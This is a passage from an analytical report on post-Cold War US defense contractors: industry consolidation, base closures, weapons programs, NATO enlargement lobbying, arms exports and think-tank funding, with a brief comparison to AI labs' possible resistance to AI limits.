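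Martin Marietta bought General Electric's aerospace business and General Dynamics' space division, then merged with Lockheed. Northrop bought Grumman. Lockheed took over the F-16 fighter from General Dynamics, and Raytheon took over an anti-radar missile from Texas Instruments. POGO, a group that monitors government waste, counts 51 aerospace and defense companies before the mergers and five after: Lockheed Martin, Boeing, Raytheon (now RTX), General Dynamics and Northrop Grumman. In 1998 the government decided that the industry had shrunk enough and blocked Lockheed Martin from buying Northrop Grumman.

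The market for major weapons is close to a monopsony, a market with one buyer, and the dinner is a good example of the buyer's power. Two officials told the industry how much of it they intended to keep, and the industry reorganized accordingly. But the reorganization also weakened the Pentagon's position, because with five large suppliers it often has only one or two companies to choose from and cannot risk letting either fail.

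In July 1993 the Pentagon also changed what GAO called a long-standing practice and let merged companies charge it for the cost of layoffs, plant closings and moves. Critics in Congress called these payments "payoffs for layoffs". The payments were legal only if officials expected the merger to save the government money overall or to preserve a critical capability.

The GAO's *Restructuring Costs Paid, Savings Realized, and Means to Ensure Benefits* (1998) examined seven mergers. The Pentagon expected to pay $856 million toward the companies' restructuring costs and to save $4.1 billion by 2000. By the end of 1997 it had paid $315 million and estimated its savings at $2.5 billion. GAO agreed that the companies' operating costs had fallen by hundreds of millions of dollars, but neither GAO nor the companies could show how much this had lowered the prices the Pentagon paid. Some of the savings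 would have happened without the mergers. Lockheed Martin credited its merger with eliminating 1,153 support jobs at its missile and space unit in 1995, but Lockheed had planned to cut 849 jobs there before it merged.

The government was also slow to collect its share of the savings. On average, a company's lower costs entered its price calculations 21 months after its merger was announced. In the meantime, the Pentagon awarded these companies more than 600 fixed-price contracts and contract changes worth about $3.9 billion, and rarely added a clause that would let it reclaim the savings.

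Contractors thus got favorable terms for shrinking but could not avoid it. The expected payments for all seven mergers totaled less than one percent of the amount by which annual procurement had fallen since 1985.

### Closing bases

Military bases are a purer test of the power of local jobs, because a base brings work to a town without a large company to lobby for it. Until 1988, towns usually kept their bases. A 1977 law required the Pentagon to notify Congress and study the environmental effects before closing a major base, which gave local politicians time and grounds to object. One of its sponsors, Congressman William Cohen of Maine, wanted to protect an Air Force base in his state. The Pentagon closed no major domestic base for the next decade.

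Dick Armey, a Republican congressman from Texas, proposed a way around the problem, and his proposal became law in 1988. Under the version Congress adopted in 1990, the defense secretary proposed a list of bases to close and an independent commission revised it. The president could then accept the list or send it back, but could not remove individual bases. The closings went ahead unless both houses of Congress voted to reject the entire list.

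Every member of Congress wanted to save the base at home, and most also wanted the Pentagon to stop paying for bases it did not need. In an ordinary bill, they could trade votes until every base survived. The commission's list made such trades impossible, and members who lost a base could vote against the list and tell their constituents they had fought to keep the base. In 1991 the House upheld the list by 364 votes to 60. Four rounds between 1988 and 1995 closed 97 major bases, including the one in Maine.

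The arrangement broke down after Clinton interfered with it. In 1995, shortly before running for reelection, he promised to keep much of the work at two bases in California and Texas that were due to close by privatizing it. Republicans accused him of buying votes. When Cohen, by then Clinton's defense secretary, asked for more rounds of closures, Congress refused, and the next round did not take place until 2005.

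### Two programs that shrank and one that survived

The manufacturers of the B-2 bomber, the Seawolf submarine and the V-22 Osprey all fought to keep their programs, and all had suppliers in many states. The B-2 and the Seawolf still lost most of their planned production, while the Osprey survived a defense secretary's four-year effort to cancel it.

Northrop designed the B-2 to carry nuclear weapons past Soviet air defenses. The Air Force planned to buy 132. Dick Cheney, the defense secretary under George H. W. Bush, cut that to 75 in 1990, and Bush stopped production at 20 in January 1992. In 1995 Northrop Grumman and its supporters campaigned for 20 more. Seven former defense secretaries endorsed the idea, and Congress added $493 million that the Pentagon had not requested. But Air Force leaders did not want to give up other aircraft to pay for more bombers, and Clinton spent the money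 on the existing fleet, including converting a test plane into the twenty-first and last B-2.

The Navy wanted 29 Seawolf submarines to hunt the newest Soviet ones. Bush tried to end the program after one. Members of Congress from Connecticut, where General Dynamics built the submarines at Groton, fought to save a second, and Clinton backed them while campaigning in the state. Congress later paid for a third, largely to keep the shipyard's skilled workers together until the Navy was ready to order a cheaper class. The effort to protect the shipyard therefore saved two of the 28 submarines at risk.

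The Osprey takes off like a helicopter and tilts its rotors forward to fly like an airplane. Cheney thought it was too expensive and left it out of every budget he proposed from 1989. Congress restored the money each time. Bell built the aircraft near Fort Worth and Boeing near Philadelphia, and members from Texas and Pennsylvania led the effort to save it. Cheney then declined to spend the money Congress had provided, and Congress's auditors ruled in 1992 that he was breaking the law. He gave way that summer, a few months before an election in which both states mattered to Bush. The Osprey entered combat service in 2007, after two crashes in 2000 killed 23 Marines.

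Contractor lobbying cannot explain why the programs fared so differently, because all three had plenty of it. Support from the armed services explains more. The Marine Corps needed to replace its Vietnam-era helicopters, and its generals kept telling Congress that the Osprey was their first choice even while the defense secretary was trying to cancel it. The Osprey's job of carrying Marines ashore also did not depend on the Soviet Union. The Air Force and the Navy had lost the main enemy that the B-2 and the Seawolf were meant to fight, and preferred to spend their shrinking budgets on other things. The Osprey had a complete iron triangle of service, committee members and companies, which was strong enough to defeat a defense secretary, while the B-2 in 1995 had only the companies and Congress.

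### Do contracts predict votes?

Political scientists have tested the influence of local contracts on a larger scale by comparing the votes of members of Congress with the military money their districts or states receive. If contracts influence votes, members from places that receive more money should support weapons more often than members with similar political views from places that receive less.

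In a 1990 article on parochialism in congressional voting, James Lindsay applied this test to strategic weapons such as long-range missiles and bombers. He found that members' general ideology predicted their votes on these weapons much better than the money at stake in their states or districts did. Liberals tended to oppose a new missile even if their constituents would help build it, and conservatives tended to support it even if their own constituents would not.

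Kenneth Mayer reached a similar conclusion in *The Political Economy of Defense Contracting* (1991). His study included subcontracts, which matter because most companies that work on a weapon never sign a contract with the Pentagon. Mayer found that contractors publicized the spread of their subcontracts in the hope of winning votes in Congress, but that this changed few votes. Local interests mattered most when a production line was about to close, because the affected members would then work hard on an issue that few of their colleagues cared about.

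Rebecca Thorpe argued in *The American Warfare State* (2014) that earlier researchers had failed to measure how much an area depended on defense work. A large contract matters less in Los Angeles, where a laid-off engineer can find other work, than in a rural area where the weapons plant is the main employer. Many areas became dependent during and after the Second World War, when the government and its suppliers placed plants outside the old industrial cities. Thorpe measured dependence by combining the amount of defense work in an area with the diversity of its economy. She found that members of Congress from dependent areas were more likely to support military spending, and that their areas received a disproportionate share of it.

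These findings are compatible. Contracts have a weak effect on the average member and a stronger one on members whose constituents have few alternatives. Lindsay's and Mayer's comparisons may also understate the effect. If a contractor's strategy is to place work in nearly every district, nearly every member has a reason to support the weapon, and a comparison between districts will find little difference. Votes also leave out proposals that never reach the floor because members expect them to lose. Thorpe's result could overstate the effect, since rural voters are often conservative and might favor a strong military even without a plant nearby.

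### Did the industry defend a floor?

In the mid-1990s, people disagreed about whether the defense budget had fallen far, even when they agreed on its size. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Percentages of Reality* (1995) objected to complaints that there had been no peace dividend, because the budget was about 40 percent below its Cold War peak. Mehuron's *The Peace Dividend* later estimated that the United States spent $2.1 trillion less from 1985 to 2004 than it would have if spending had stayed at the 1985 level.

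Both figures measure from peak spending. Lawrence Korb, the former Pentagon official who criticized Team B, told The American Prospect that 1985 was a misleading base because Reagan had raised spending by more than 50 percent in the preceding five years. The magazine calculated that the 1996 budget was still 85 percent of the Cold War average. Congressional Research Service figures support Korb's objection. In 2003 dollars, the United States spent $305 billion on defense in 1998, more than the $291 billion it spent in 1976, the year of Team B's report.

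The armed services and elected leaders were mostly responsible for the floor under defense spending after the Cold War. Critics of the arms industry conclude that contractors and the services gave up Reagan's increase but defended this floor. Colin Powell began planning a force about a quarter smaller soon after becoming chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in 1989, partly so that the military and not Congress would decide what to cut. In 1991 he joked that he was running out of villains and was down to Fidel Castro and Kim Il Sung. Aspin's 1993 review of military strategy then justified most of the remaining budget by calling for enough forces to fight two regional wars at nearly the same time, against countries such as Iraq and North Korea.

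Contractors did badly if they were trying to defend the spending floor. Procurement in 1998 was a fifth lower than in 1976, and procurement and research combined were back at their 1976 level only because research spending had risen. Most companies responded to the cuts by merging, leaving the business or looking for customers abroad.

These cuts contradict the strong theory, in which contractors decide how much the country spends, but fit a more limited one. Contractors have real influence over which weapons the Pentagon buys, especially when a military service also wants the weapon, as the Osprey and the last Seawolfs show. Their influence over total spending is weaker and works mainly by slowing cuts in places like those Thorpe studied. There is even less evidence that they set strategy in these years, since Powell and Aspin chose the two-war standard for military and political reasons.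 The limits on AI that an alliance between the government and labs might resist would usually be questions of strategy, so contractors' success in saving particular weapons is only a modest reason to expect labs to block such limits.

### Spending since 1998

The budget began to rise before the attacks of September 2001. It grew by 5 percent after inflation in 1999, when the federal government had a surplus and the military chiefs were telling Congress that units lacked spare parts and training. By 2003 it was 28 percent above its 1998 level, and the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq then raised it above its peak under Reagan. Contractors had lobbied for more money throughout the 1990s with little success, so the attacks and the wars explain the size of the increase much better than lobbying does.

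Contractors faced a second test in 2011, when Congress agreed to automatic spending cuts, known as sequestration, if it could not find other ways to reduce the deficit. The contractors' trade association paid for a study predicting that the military cuts would eliminate a million jobs, and Lockheed Martin said it might send layoff notices to its whole workforce just before the 2012 election. The cuts still took effect in March 2013. Congress relaxed the limits later that year and several times afterward, which fits the view that the industry can soften cuts more easily than it can prevent them.

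Hartung and Semler (2025), in *Profits of War*, calculate that total military spending almost doubled after inflation from 2000 to 2025, to $1.06 trillion. The 2025 figure includes $156 billion from a law that Republicans passed through reconciliation. Contractors' share of the Pentagon's budget also grew, from an average of 41 percent in the 1990s to 54 percent from 2020 to 2024, when contracts came to $2.4 trillion. These contracts pay for fuel, maintenance and medical care as well as weapons. The five companies that emerged from the mergers received $771 billion of the $2.4 trillion, about a third, including $313 billion for Lockheed Martin.

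Hartung and Semler think contractors' political power keeps military spending high, noting that the budget did not fall when American troops left Afghanistan in 2021. By then, officials had turned their attention to China, whose military was growing quickly. Contractors had good reason to encourage that shift, but the Chinese buildup was real. Hartung argues in Foreign Policy In Focus that the five companies have more established support in Congress than newer rivals such as SpaceX, Palantir and Anduril, because they have spread jobs to almost every state and district. He adds that the government could avoid a fight between the two groups by paying both, which would require a budget well above $1 trillion.

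The Trump administration proposed a $1.5 trillion defense budget for 2027, an increase of nearly 50 percent meant to replace weapons used in the war with Iran and to pay for new ones (Rainey, 2026, *Pentagon Lowers Its Sights on $1.5 Trillion Budget Request*). Although the president wanted the increase and it would have benefited both old and new contractors, Pentagon officials were preparing for about $1.1 trillion by late October. Republican leaders in the Senate said they lacked the votes for the $350 billion they had hoped to pass through reconciliation, and some House Republicans objected to the administration's foreign policy or to more military spending.

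Even the smaller figure would be very large. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends $1.07 trillion and calls it the largest annual defense appropriation in American history, adjusted for inflation. The committee notes that because the economy has grown so much, this is only 3.22 percent of GDP, close to the 1998 share. Congress had not agreed on a final amount by early December, and temporary funding was due to expire on the 11th. Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defense spending subcommittee, expected a total closer to $1 trillion and said there was no time left for the reconciliation bill that Golden Dome needs, according to Beinart's *Coons* (2026).

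## Contractor lobbying for NATO enlargement and arms exports

As orders at home fell in the 1990s, American arms companies looked for buyers abroad, and central Europe was one of the more promising regions. In 1996 Bruce Jackson, a Lockheed Martin executive, co-founded the US Committee to Expand NATO. It wanted the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO), a mutual defense alliance, to admit former members of the Soviet bloc, beginning with Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic. These countries' forces used Soviet equipment that worked poorly with NATO's, so membership would give them a reason to buy Western weapons. *Expanding Nato Means Boon For Arms Makers*, The Spokesman-Review's reprint of a June 1997 New York Times article, quotes a trade group's estimate that fighter jets alone could bring in $10 billion.

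### The Committee and its money

The Committee had supporters in both parties. Militarist Monitor's *U.S. Committee on NATO* names Greg Craig, a Democratic lawyer, as the other founder. The board included Richard Perle, who had advised Reagan at Reykjavik; Paul Wolfowitz, who had advised Team B; and Stephen Hadley, whose law firm represented Lockheed Martin.

Hartung described the campaign in the World Policy Institute's *Welfare for Weapons Dealers 1998*. The Committee briefed more than a third of the Senate, handed out fact sheets at hearings and bought full-page advertisements in *Roll Call*, a newspaper widely read in Congress. It worked with Polish and Hungarian American groups. In the summer of 1997 it hosted a dinner at which Secretary of State Madeleine Albright spoke to twelve senators in favor of enlargement. Another guest was Bernard Schwartz of Lockheed Martin, the largest individual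 donor of unrestricted money to the Democratic Party in the previous election. A few weeks later he gave $50,000 to the party's fund for Senate campaigns.

The Committee published nothing about its funding. Jackson told the magazine Euromoney that he paid his own way with money from investment banking, and that Lockheed Martin had funded none of his groups. He also said the company disapproved of the work and tried to fire him. The American Prospect's *Minister Without Portfolio* (2003) questions this, because Lockheed Martin made him a vice president in 1999. But a diplomat quoted in *Bruce Jackson*, Evans's Euromoney profile, also recalled that the company disliked his campaigning. Hartung identified one donor connected to a contractor, a lobbyist for the shipbuilder Tenneco. Even if Lockheed Martin never funded the Committee, it paid Jackson's salary while he lobbied for a policy from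 which it expected to profit.

Press reports in 1998 gave a much larger figure for the industry's spending. Gottlieb and Malin (1998), in *Buy Now, Pay Later*, cite the New York Times for the claim that the largest contractors had spent $51 million on lobbying in two years, mainly to promote enlargement. Democracy Now!'s *Growing Opposition Stalls NATO Expansion* treats the whole sum as spent on winning the Senate vote. Both probably overstate the spending on enlargement. A column by an editor of the magazine *In These Times*, carried by Gay Today, gives about $50 million as the total that the six largest arms makers spent on lobbying Congress, and in those years the same companies were also lobbying about the B-2 bomber, missile defense and export loans. The disclosure law required companies to report their total spending and the issues they lobbied on, but not how much they spent on each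 issue, so nobody outside the companies knows how much they spent on NATO.

Contractors' sales efforts in central Europe were more direct. In October 1996 Lockheed Martin gave free "defense planning seminars" to officials in the three countries. The Polish seminar included a map of possible threats, with arrows converging on Poland and a count of 860 enemy fighters. It also included a "Best Acquisition Plan" under which Poland would lease seven fighters and buy 24 more on credit. In April 1997 Norman Augustine, then the company's chief executive, toured the region. According to Hartung's *Pentagon Welfare*, Augustine offered to support Romania's bid for NATO membership if the country bought an $82 million radar system.

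### The price of enlargement

Congress wanted to know what enlargement would cost, and the highest published estimate was more than 300 times the lowest. *NATO Expansion* (Ek, 1998), a Congressional Research Service report, explains the first four estimates in the table.

| Estimate | Total cost | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| CBO, March 1996 | $21–125 billion | Five levels of defense for four new members, the highest with NATO forces based there |
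| RAND | $10–110 billion | A similar range, with $42 billion for the option it emphasized |
| Clinton administration, February 1997 | $27–35 billion | New members' forces, allied reinforcements and shared facilities, 1997–2009 |
| NATO staff, late 1997 | $1.5 billion | Additions to NATO's common budget only, over ten years |
| World Policy Institute, 1998 | Up to $500 billion | A dozen or more new members |

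The administration assumed that Russia posed no serious threat and that new members would pay to modernize their own forces, so it estimated the US share of the cost at only $1.5 to $2 billion. NATO's staff then excluded spending from national military budgets. The United States paid about a quarter of NATO's common budget, so its estimated share fell to roughly $400 million over ten years. Spread over about 120 million tax returns, that is 33 cents a year, so the Committee could tell senators that enlargement would cost each taxpayer about as much as a candy bar.

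Hartung's estimate has the opposite fault. He took the CBO's most expensive case, which included moving NATO troops into the new member states, and multiplied it by four to allow for later members. He then assumed American taxpayers would pay a third to a half of the total, or as much as $250 billion.

Tom Harkin, a Democratic senator from Iowa, made a better objection in a speech that appears in Disarmament Diplomacy's *NATO Expansion Concerns in Senate* (1998). He complained that the $400 million left out loans and grants to the new members. Hartung counted more than $1.2 billion of these in three years, though borrowers were supposed to repay much of it. The Pentagon also expected few losses on the loans. For 1998 it proposed setting aside $20 million to cover losses on $402 million in loans to central and eastern Europe, or 5 cents on the dollar, compared with 15 cents for Greece and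 Turkey.

Leaving the loans out of the estimate was convenient for contractors. They wanted the new members to buy many weapons, while supporters of enlargement were promising taxpayers that enlargement would cost almost nothing. American loans let poor countries buy expensive aircraft without raising the official cost.

### The Senate debate

George Kennan, the diplomat who had devised the strategy of containing the Soviet Union, called enlargement "the most fateful error" of American policy since the Cold War. He and most American experts on Russia thought it would turn Russia from a possible partner back into an enemy. Besides costing money, enlargement put arms control at risk. Senators who agreed with Kennan pointed out that the Russian parliament had still not ratified the START II missile treaty, and warned that Russia would rely more on nuclear weapons because its conventional forces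 were in decline.

Supporters replied that the new members had their own reasons for seeking protection. Soviet troops had crushed a revolt in Hungary in 1956 and a reform movement in Czechoslovakia in 1968, and had kept a communist government in power in Poland. Twelve countries in the region wanted to join, and supporters argued that refusing them to calm Moscow would have given Russia a say over the alliances of countries it had recently dominated. Opponents of enlargement see Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 as the reaction Kennan feared, while supporters note that Russia has invaded Georgia and Ukraine, which were outside NATO, but no NATO member.

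On 30 April 1998 the Senate approved the three new members by 80 votes to 19. Boese (1998), in *Senate Approves NATO Expansion, Signals Caution on Future Rounds*, reports that support for further enlargement was much weaker. John Warner, a Republican from Virginia, proposed a three-year pause on further invitations, which the Senate rejected by 59 votes to 41. Jesse Helms, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, voted for the pause. According to the research group BASIC (2018), the administration had already accepted Helms's conditions on Russia's role in the alliance to win his support for the first three members.

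Gottlieb and Malin attribute the lopsided vote to money, arguing that contractors, the administration and donors to Congress formed a coalition that no comparably wealthy group opposed. Goldgeier (2016), in *Process, Politics, and Policy*, agrees that enlargement had no large organized opposition, only academics and columnists. But the lack of opposition can also explain the vote without contractor influence, because a senator could please Polish American voters and the president at little political risk.

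### Who decided

Clinton committed to enlargement about two years before the Committee existed. In April 1993 Václav Havel and Lech Wałęsa, the Czech and Polish presidents, pressed him in Washington to admit their countries. George H. W. Bush had turned them down, but Time's *How Clinton Decided on NATO Expansion* reports that Clinton was intrigued. In January 1994 he said in Prague that the question was no longer whether NATO would take in new members but when and how.

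Goldgeier writes that in 1993 it was hard to find anyone in Congress or the administration who thought enlargement was a good idea, and that almost all the Pentagon officials who worked on NATO or Russia opposed it. The military did not want to defend more countries and feared losing Russia's cooperation. According to *A Europe Whole and Free*, a review of Goldgeier's book, Anthony Lake, the national security adviser, and Richard Holbrooke, an assistant secretary of state, kept the proposal alive. Lake believed that promoting democracy should guide American foreign policy.

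The next dispute was about how fast to enlarge NATO. William Perry, by then secretary of defense, asked Clinton for a National Security Council meeting and argued for waiting a few years. *NATO expansion and the US-Russian relationship* quotes Perry's memoir, in which he recalls that Vice President Al Gore argued against him and won. Ronald Asmus, who worked on enlargement at the State Department, presents the policy as a plan to secure democracy in the eastern half of Europe, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ron Asmus Gives Insiders Account How Clinton Administration Shaped Alliance New Era*. Asmus was defending his own work, but declassified documents support the outline of his account.

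Historians disagree more about domestic politics. Goldgeier rejects both the critics' claim that Clinton was buying Polish American votes and the officials' claim that politics was irrelevant. Sarotte (2019), in *How to Enlarge NATO*, gives politics more weight. The Republicans had endorsed enlargement in their platform for the 1994 elections, and she argues that their victory, along with Russian missteps and pressure from central Europe, did the most to defeat officials who preferred a slower approach. Both could be right, because Sarotte is writing about how fast NATO would grow, while Goldgeier also explains why Clinton took up the idea.

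None of these accounts gives contractors a significant part in the decision. Companies could have lobbied quietly before 1996, but even Hartung concedes that Lockheed Martin and Boeing "did not dream up the idea." *The Role of Defense Contractors in NATO's Eastward Expansion* (Williams, 2011), a thesis on the Hungarian case, found little information about what the companies did. The Pentagon's opposition also makes an iron triangle of contractors, Congress and the Pentagon unlikely.

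Some people still hold contractors responsible for enlargement. Profit from weapons sales was "a major factor" in it, according to an advertisement described in an article on the Eisenhower Media Network's website. The network's main donor said that "in the end, money won."

### What the lobbying could still change

The Committee may have widened the margin of the Senate vote. Jackson told Evans that about 80 percent of think tanks publicly opposed enlargement in 1995, and that his group organized more than 1,000 meetings with members of Congress. But 15 senators who supported the treaty would have had to change sides to defeat it. *President & Congress*, Hamster's study for a NATO fellowship, argues that the Senate had little left to oppose by 1998 because both parties had already adopted the policy.

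Warner's pause is a better candidate, since about ten more votes would have passed it. But its effect would have been small, because NATO did not issue its next invitations until November 2002, after a three-year pause would probably have ended.

The industry had the best chance of influencing what the new members bought, but its success was mixed. Poland announced in April 1997 that it intended to acquire 250 fighters, according to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group. In 2003 it ordered 48 F-16s from Lockheed Martin. Hungary and the Czech Republic each leased 14 Gripen fighters from Sweden. NATO membership required equipment that worked with the allies', but it did not have to be American.

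The Polish contract cost about $3.5 billion, including training and support, or $73 million per aircraft. The total was about a third of the $10 billion that the industry had predicted for the region's fighter market. The US government backed a loan usually reported as $3.8 billion, more than the full price. Evans describes the financing as a $5.5 billion deal that JPMorgan arranged and the US government guaranteed. The additional $1.7 billion may be interest, but Evans does not break down the total.

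The loan let Poland pay Lockheed Martin as the aircraft were delivered and repay the money over many years. If Poland had defaulted, American taxpayers would have owed the balance, while the company would have kept its payment. Lockheed Martin also promised offsets, meaning investments and orders that return some of the money to the buyer's economy. In 1996 it had offered central European countries offsets worth 100 percent of the price. Poland obtained about $6 billion in offsets, or roughly 170 percent of the price, though such totals usually include some business that would have happened anyway.

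Jackson rejected the view that enlargement was a scheme to sell weapons, arguing that eastern Europe was a tiny market compared with Singapore or Israel and that new members had modernized more slowly than expected. For the first decade he was largely right. Poland became one of the American arms industry's best customers only later, and more because it feared Russia than because of the 1996 seminars. It ordered 32 F-35 fighters in 2020 and, after the invasion of Ukraine, 96 Apache helicopters worth about $10 billion.

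The campaign also gave its organizers relationships they could use for other purposes. Jackson told The American Prospect that the White House asked him in 2002 to "do for Iraq what you did for NATO," and he set up the Committee for the Liberation of Iraq. Early in 2003, after he had left Lockheed Martin, he helped ten countries that hoped to join NATO write a declaration supporting the American case for war, and told their foreign ministers that signing it would help them win approval in Washington.

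### From the 1992 fighter sales to Latin America

Contractors' lobbying for NATO enlargement was part of a wider effort to sell American weapons abroad. In 1977 President Carter declared that arms exports should be used as a tool of foreign policy only in exceptional cases, and his administration all but stopped selling advanced aircraft to Latin America. Reagan dropped the general policy but mostly kept the restriction on aircraft sales to Latin America.

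During the 1992 election campaign, jobs became an open argument for arms exports. General Dynamics had announced thousands of job cuts at its F-16 plant in Fort Worth, Texas. On 2 September, President Bush announced at the plant that he would allow the sale of 150 F-16s to Taiwan. Nine days later, he told McDonnell Douglas workers in St. Louis that he would sell 72 F-15s to Saudi Arabia. McDonnell Douglas had campaigned for that sale by publicizing the jobs it would support. Bush's Democratic opponent, Bill Clinton, endorsed both sales.

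Taiwan and Saudi Arabia had both asked for the aircraft, and there were strategic arguments for selling. China had just bought modern fighters from Russia, and Iraq had threatened Saudi Arabia two years earlier. But the suppliers, or at least their workers' votes, probably determined the timing. Taiwan had sought F-16s for about a decade, and Bush approved them two months before an election in which he needed to win Texas.

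The sale to Taiwan also set back talks on restricting arms exports. After the 1991 Gulf War, Bush had proposed that the five largest arms exporters limit their sales to the Middle East. China, one of the five, considered the F-16 sale a breach of an American promise to reduce arms sales to Taiwan and stopped attending the talks, which never resumed. The five governments had already disagreed about which weapons to cover, so the talks might have failed anyway.

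Clinton's February 1995 policy on conventional arms transfers made the effect on American industry one of the criteria for judging a sale. Earlier presidents had taken jobs into account, but this policy made it legitimate for officials to say so. The World Policy Institute report counts about 6,300 federal employees who promoted arms exports in 1996 and 1997, at a cost of $410 million a year. Clinton himself telephoned the leader of the United Arab Emirates to recommend the F-16, and the American ambassador in Prague told the Czech defense minister that she hoped his government would "buy American."

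Contractors also wanted the government to guarantee loans to their foreign customers. An advisory committee under Augustine had recommended this in 1988, and the law that took effect in 1996 allowed up to $15 billion in guarantees. In August 1995 Senator Dale Bumpers of Arkansas tried to remove the program and lost by 58 votes to 41. Hartung calculated that senators who voted to keep it received an average of $18,113 from arms exporters in the 1995–96 election cycle, compared with $7,731 for those who voted against it. The donations may not have changed votes, since companies give to senators who already support them and part of the money arrived after the vote.

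The industry lobbied for the program for seven years and won it, but then made little use of it. Borrowers had to pay fees high enough to cover the risk of default, which made the guarantees unattractive to countries that could borrow elsewhere. By late 1998 the Pentagon had guaranteed one loan, $16.7 million for Romania to buy drones, or about 0.1 percent of the program's limit.

In August 1997 Clinton ended the near-ban on selling advanced weapons to Latin America and said he would judge requests case by case. Lockheed Martin and McDonnell Douglas had lobbied for the change because Chile was looking for new fighters. Carter and Óscar Arias, a former president of Costa Rica, had asked the region's governments to observe a moratorium instead. Supporters of the change argued that the region's governments were now elected and that Chile would otherwise buy from Europe. Chile ordered ten F-16s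 in 2002. This is the clearest case from the 1990s of contractors helping to end a restriction on arms exports, though the change led to few sales.

### How exports create opponents of restraint

American arms exports are now much larger. In the 2024 fiscal year the US government arranged $117.9 billion in sales and military assistance to other governments. It also licensed companies to sell up to another $200.8 billion directly, although companies do not complete every licensed sale. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that the United States supplied 43 percent of the world's exports of major weapons from 2020 to 2024, up from 35 percent in the preceding five years.

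A large sale gives people in both countries a reason to oppose later limits on arms exports. Workers at home come to depend on foreign orders, especially when the Pentagon has stopped buying the same product. The Air Force ordered its last older-model F-15s around 2001. Orders from countries such as Saudi Arabia and Qatar kept the St. Louis plant open long enough for the Air Force to start buying a new version in 2020. A ban on sales to the Gulf during those years would have closed the plant before the Air Force could buy the new version.

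The buyer also becomes dependent on the seller, because a fighter needs spare parts, software and trained mechanics for 30 years or more. The buyer's air force therefore wants good relations with the seller and more of the same equipment. Offsets give local factories the same interest. Foreign governments hire lobbyists in Washington to protect the supply, and their requests let American companies argue that a sale helps diplomacy as well as jobs. Companies also argue that a rival country will make any sale the United States refuses. Nvidia has made the same argument about selling chips to China.

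In 2019, these interests helped defeat an attempt by Congress to block about $8 billion in arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Both houses voted to block the sales after Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi and Saudi aircraft killed many civilians in Yemen. President Trump vetoed the resolutions, and the Senate failed to override him. Trump had earlier said that canceling Saudi orders would cost American jobs and send the business to Russia and China. He also wanted Saudi help against Iran, so he might have vetoed the resolutions even if no jobs had been at stake.

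The government can still stop a sale that conflicts with its own military plans. In the same month as the vetoes, the Trump administration expelled Turkey from the F-35 program for buying a Russian air defense system. The Pentagon had wanted Turkey out because the system's radar could have helped Moscow learn how to detect the plane. Turkey had planned to buy 100 of the aircraft, and Turkish companies made hundreds of their parts, so Lockheed Martin lost a major customer and had to find new suppliers.

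## Contractor and AI company money in policy research institutes

Bruce Jackson has said that most think tanks opposed NATO enlargement when he began lobbying for it. Think tanks are institutes, mostly nonprofits, that study public policy and try to influence it. Their scholars testify before Congress, suggest questions for hearings, help draft bills and explain the news to reporters. Many take government jobs when their party wins an election and return when it loses.

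Arms manufacturers have long funded some policy research. After 1945, they and the federal government funded new centers that supported America's rise as a military power, according to the French institute Ifri (2025). Companies must report what they spend on lobbyists, but neither they nor think tanks have to publish donations. The Center for Security Policy took contractor money while openly campaigning for missile defense. The influence of donations is harder to judge at institutes known for neutral expertise.

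### What contractors give

The Quincy Institute's *Big Ideas and Big Money*, published in January 2025, is the fullest public record of these donations. Ben Freeman and Nick Cleveland-Stout searched the annual reports and donor lists of 50 prominent think tanks from 2019 to 2023 for gifts from the 100 largest defense companies and nine others, including Palantir. Many institutes report only a range for each gift, so the researchers counted the lowest figure, which makes their totals minimums.

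Contractors gave at least $34.7 million over the five years, including $5.6 million from Northrop Grumman. The Atlantic Council received $10.2 million, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) $6.6 million and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) $4.1 million, together 60 percent of the total. Foreign governments gave about three times as much as contractors. Eighteen of the 50 institutes named no donors. Low disclosure seems to be typical of North American institutes. On Think Tanks' *Do US think tanks have a financial disclosure problem?* (2025) reports that 35 percent of those surveyed in the region disclosed their funders, compared with 67 percent in Asia.

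Institutes that keep their donors secret supplied 34 percent of the think tank witnesses who appeared before the House Foreign Affairs Committee from 2021 to 2024. House rules ask witnesses to declare conflicts of interest on a form, but many ignore it, and the Senate has no such rule. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute complied when he testified about a Pentagon drone program, listing money from Northrop Grumman, Lockheed Martin and the drone maker General Atomics.

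The Quincy Institute's *Think Tank Funding Tracker Provides Insight into Cheerleading of Iran War* (2026) reports an update that covers 75 institutes and puts contractors' gifts in 2024 at $7 million, about the same yearly rate as before. It suggests that donations from contractors and foreign governments might explain why so many institutes backed the American attack on Iran in February 2026. The database cannot support this explanation, because its data do not imply causation, as the 2025 brief cautioned, and because the three institutes that Cleveland-Stout criticizes by name for promoting the war disclose no donors.

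### Whom the newspapers quoted on Ukraine

Freeman had already looked for a link between money and public debate in *Defense Contractor Funded Think Tanks Dominate Ukraine Debate*, which the Quincy Institute published in June 2023. He counted mentions of 33 leading foreign policy institutes in articles about American military support for Ukraine that the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* published from March 2022 to January 2023.

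| Source of funds | Institutes | Mentions | Mentions per institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some money from the Pentagon or its contractors | 21 | 1,064 | 50.7 |
| No such money | 6 | 147 | 24.5 |
| Not disclosed | 6 | 36 | 6.0 |

Institutes with defense money received 85 percent of the mentions, about seven times as many as institutes without it. But there were three and a half times as many institutes with defense money, so on average each received about twice as many mentions as an institute without it. Large institutes attract both donors and reporters, which could explain that difference.

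The result also depends on what counts as defense money. Freeman's first group includes the Carnegie Endowment, which gets less than 1 percent of its funds from contractors, and RAND, which works for the Pentagon but refuses money from arms makers. Moving both out of the group lowers its share of the mentions from 85 to 72 percent.

Freeman then read samples of the institutes' publications and their scholars' comments to reporters. Scholars at institutes with substantial contractor money often called for sending tanks or missiles, or for higher military spending. Carnegie's scholars mostly explained Russian politics, and Human Rights Watch, which takes no defense money, documented war crimes. Freeman acknowledges that this is a correlation. Part of it comes from the subjects the institutes study, since a human rights group would be unlikely to recommend tanks whoever funded it. His firmest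 finding is that none of the press mentions he examined disclosed the defense money.

### How donations could change advice

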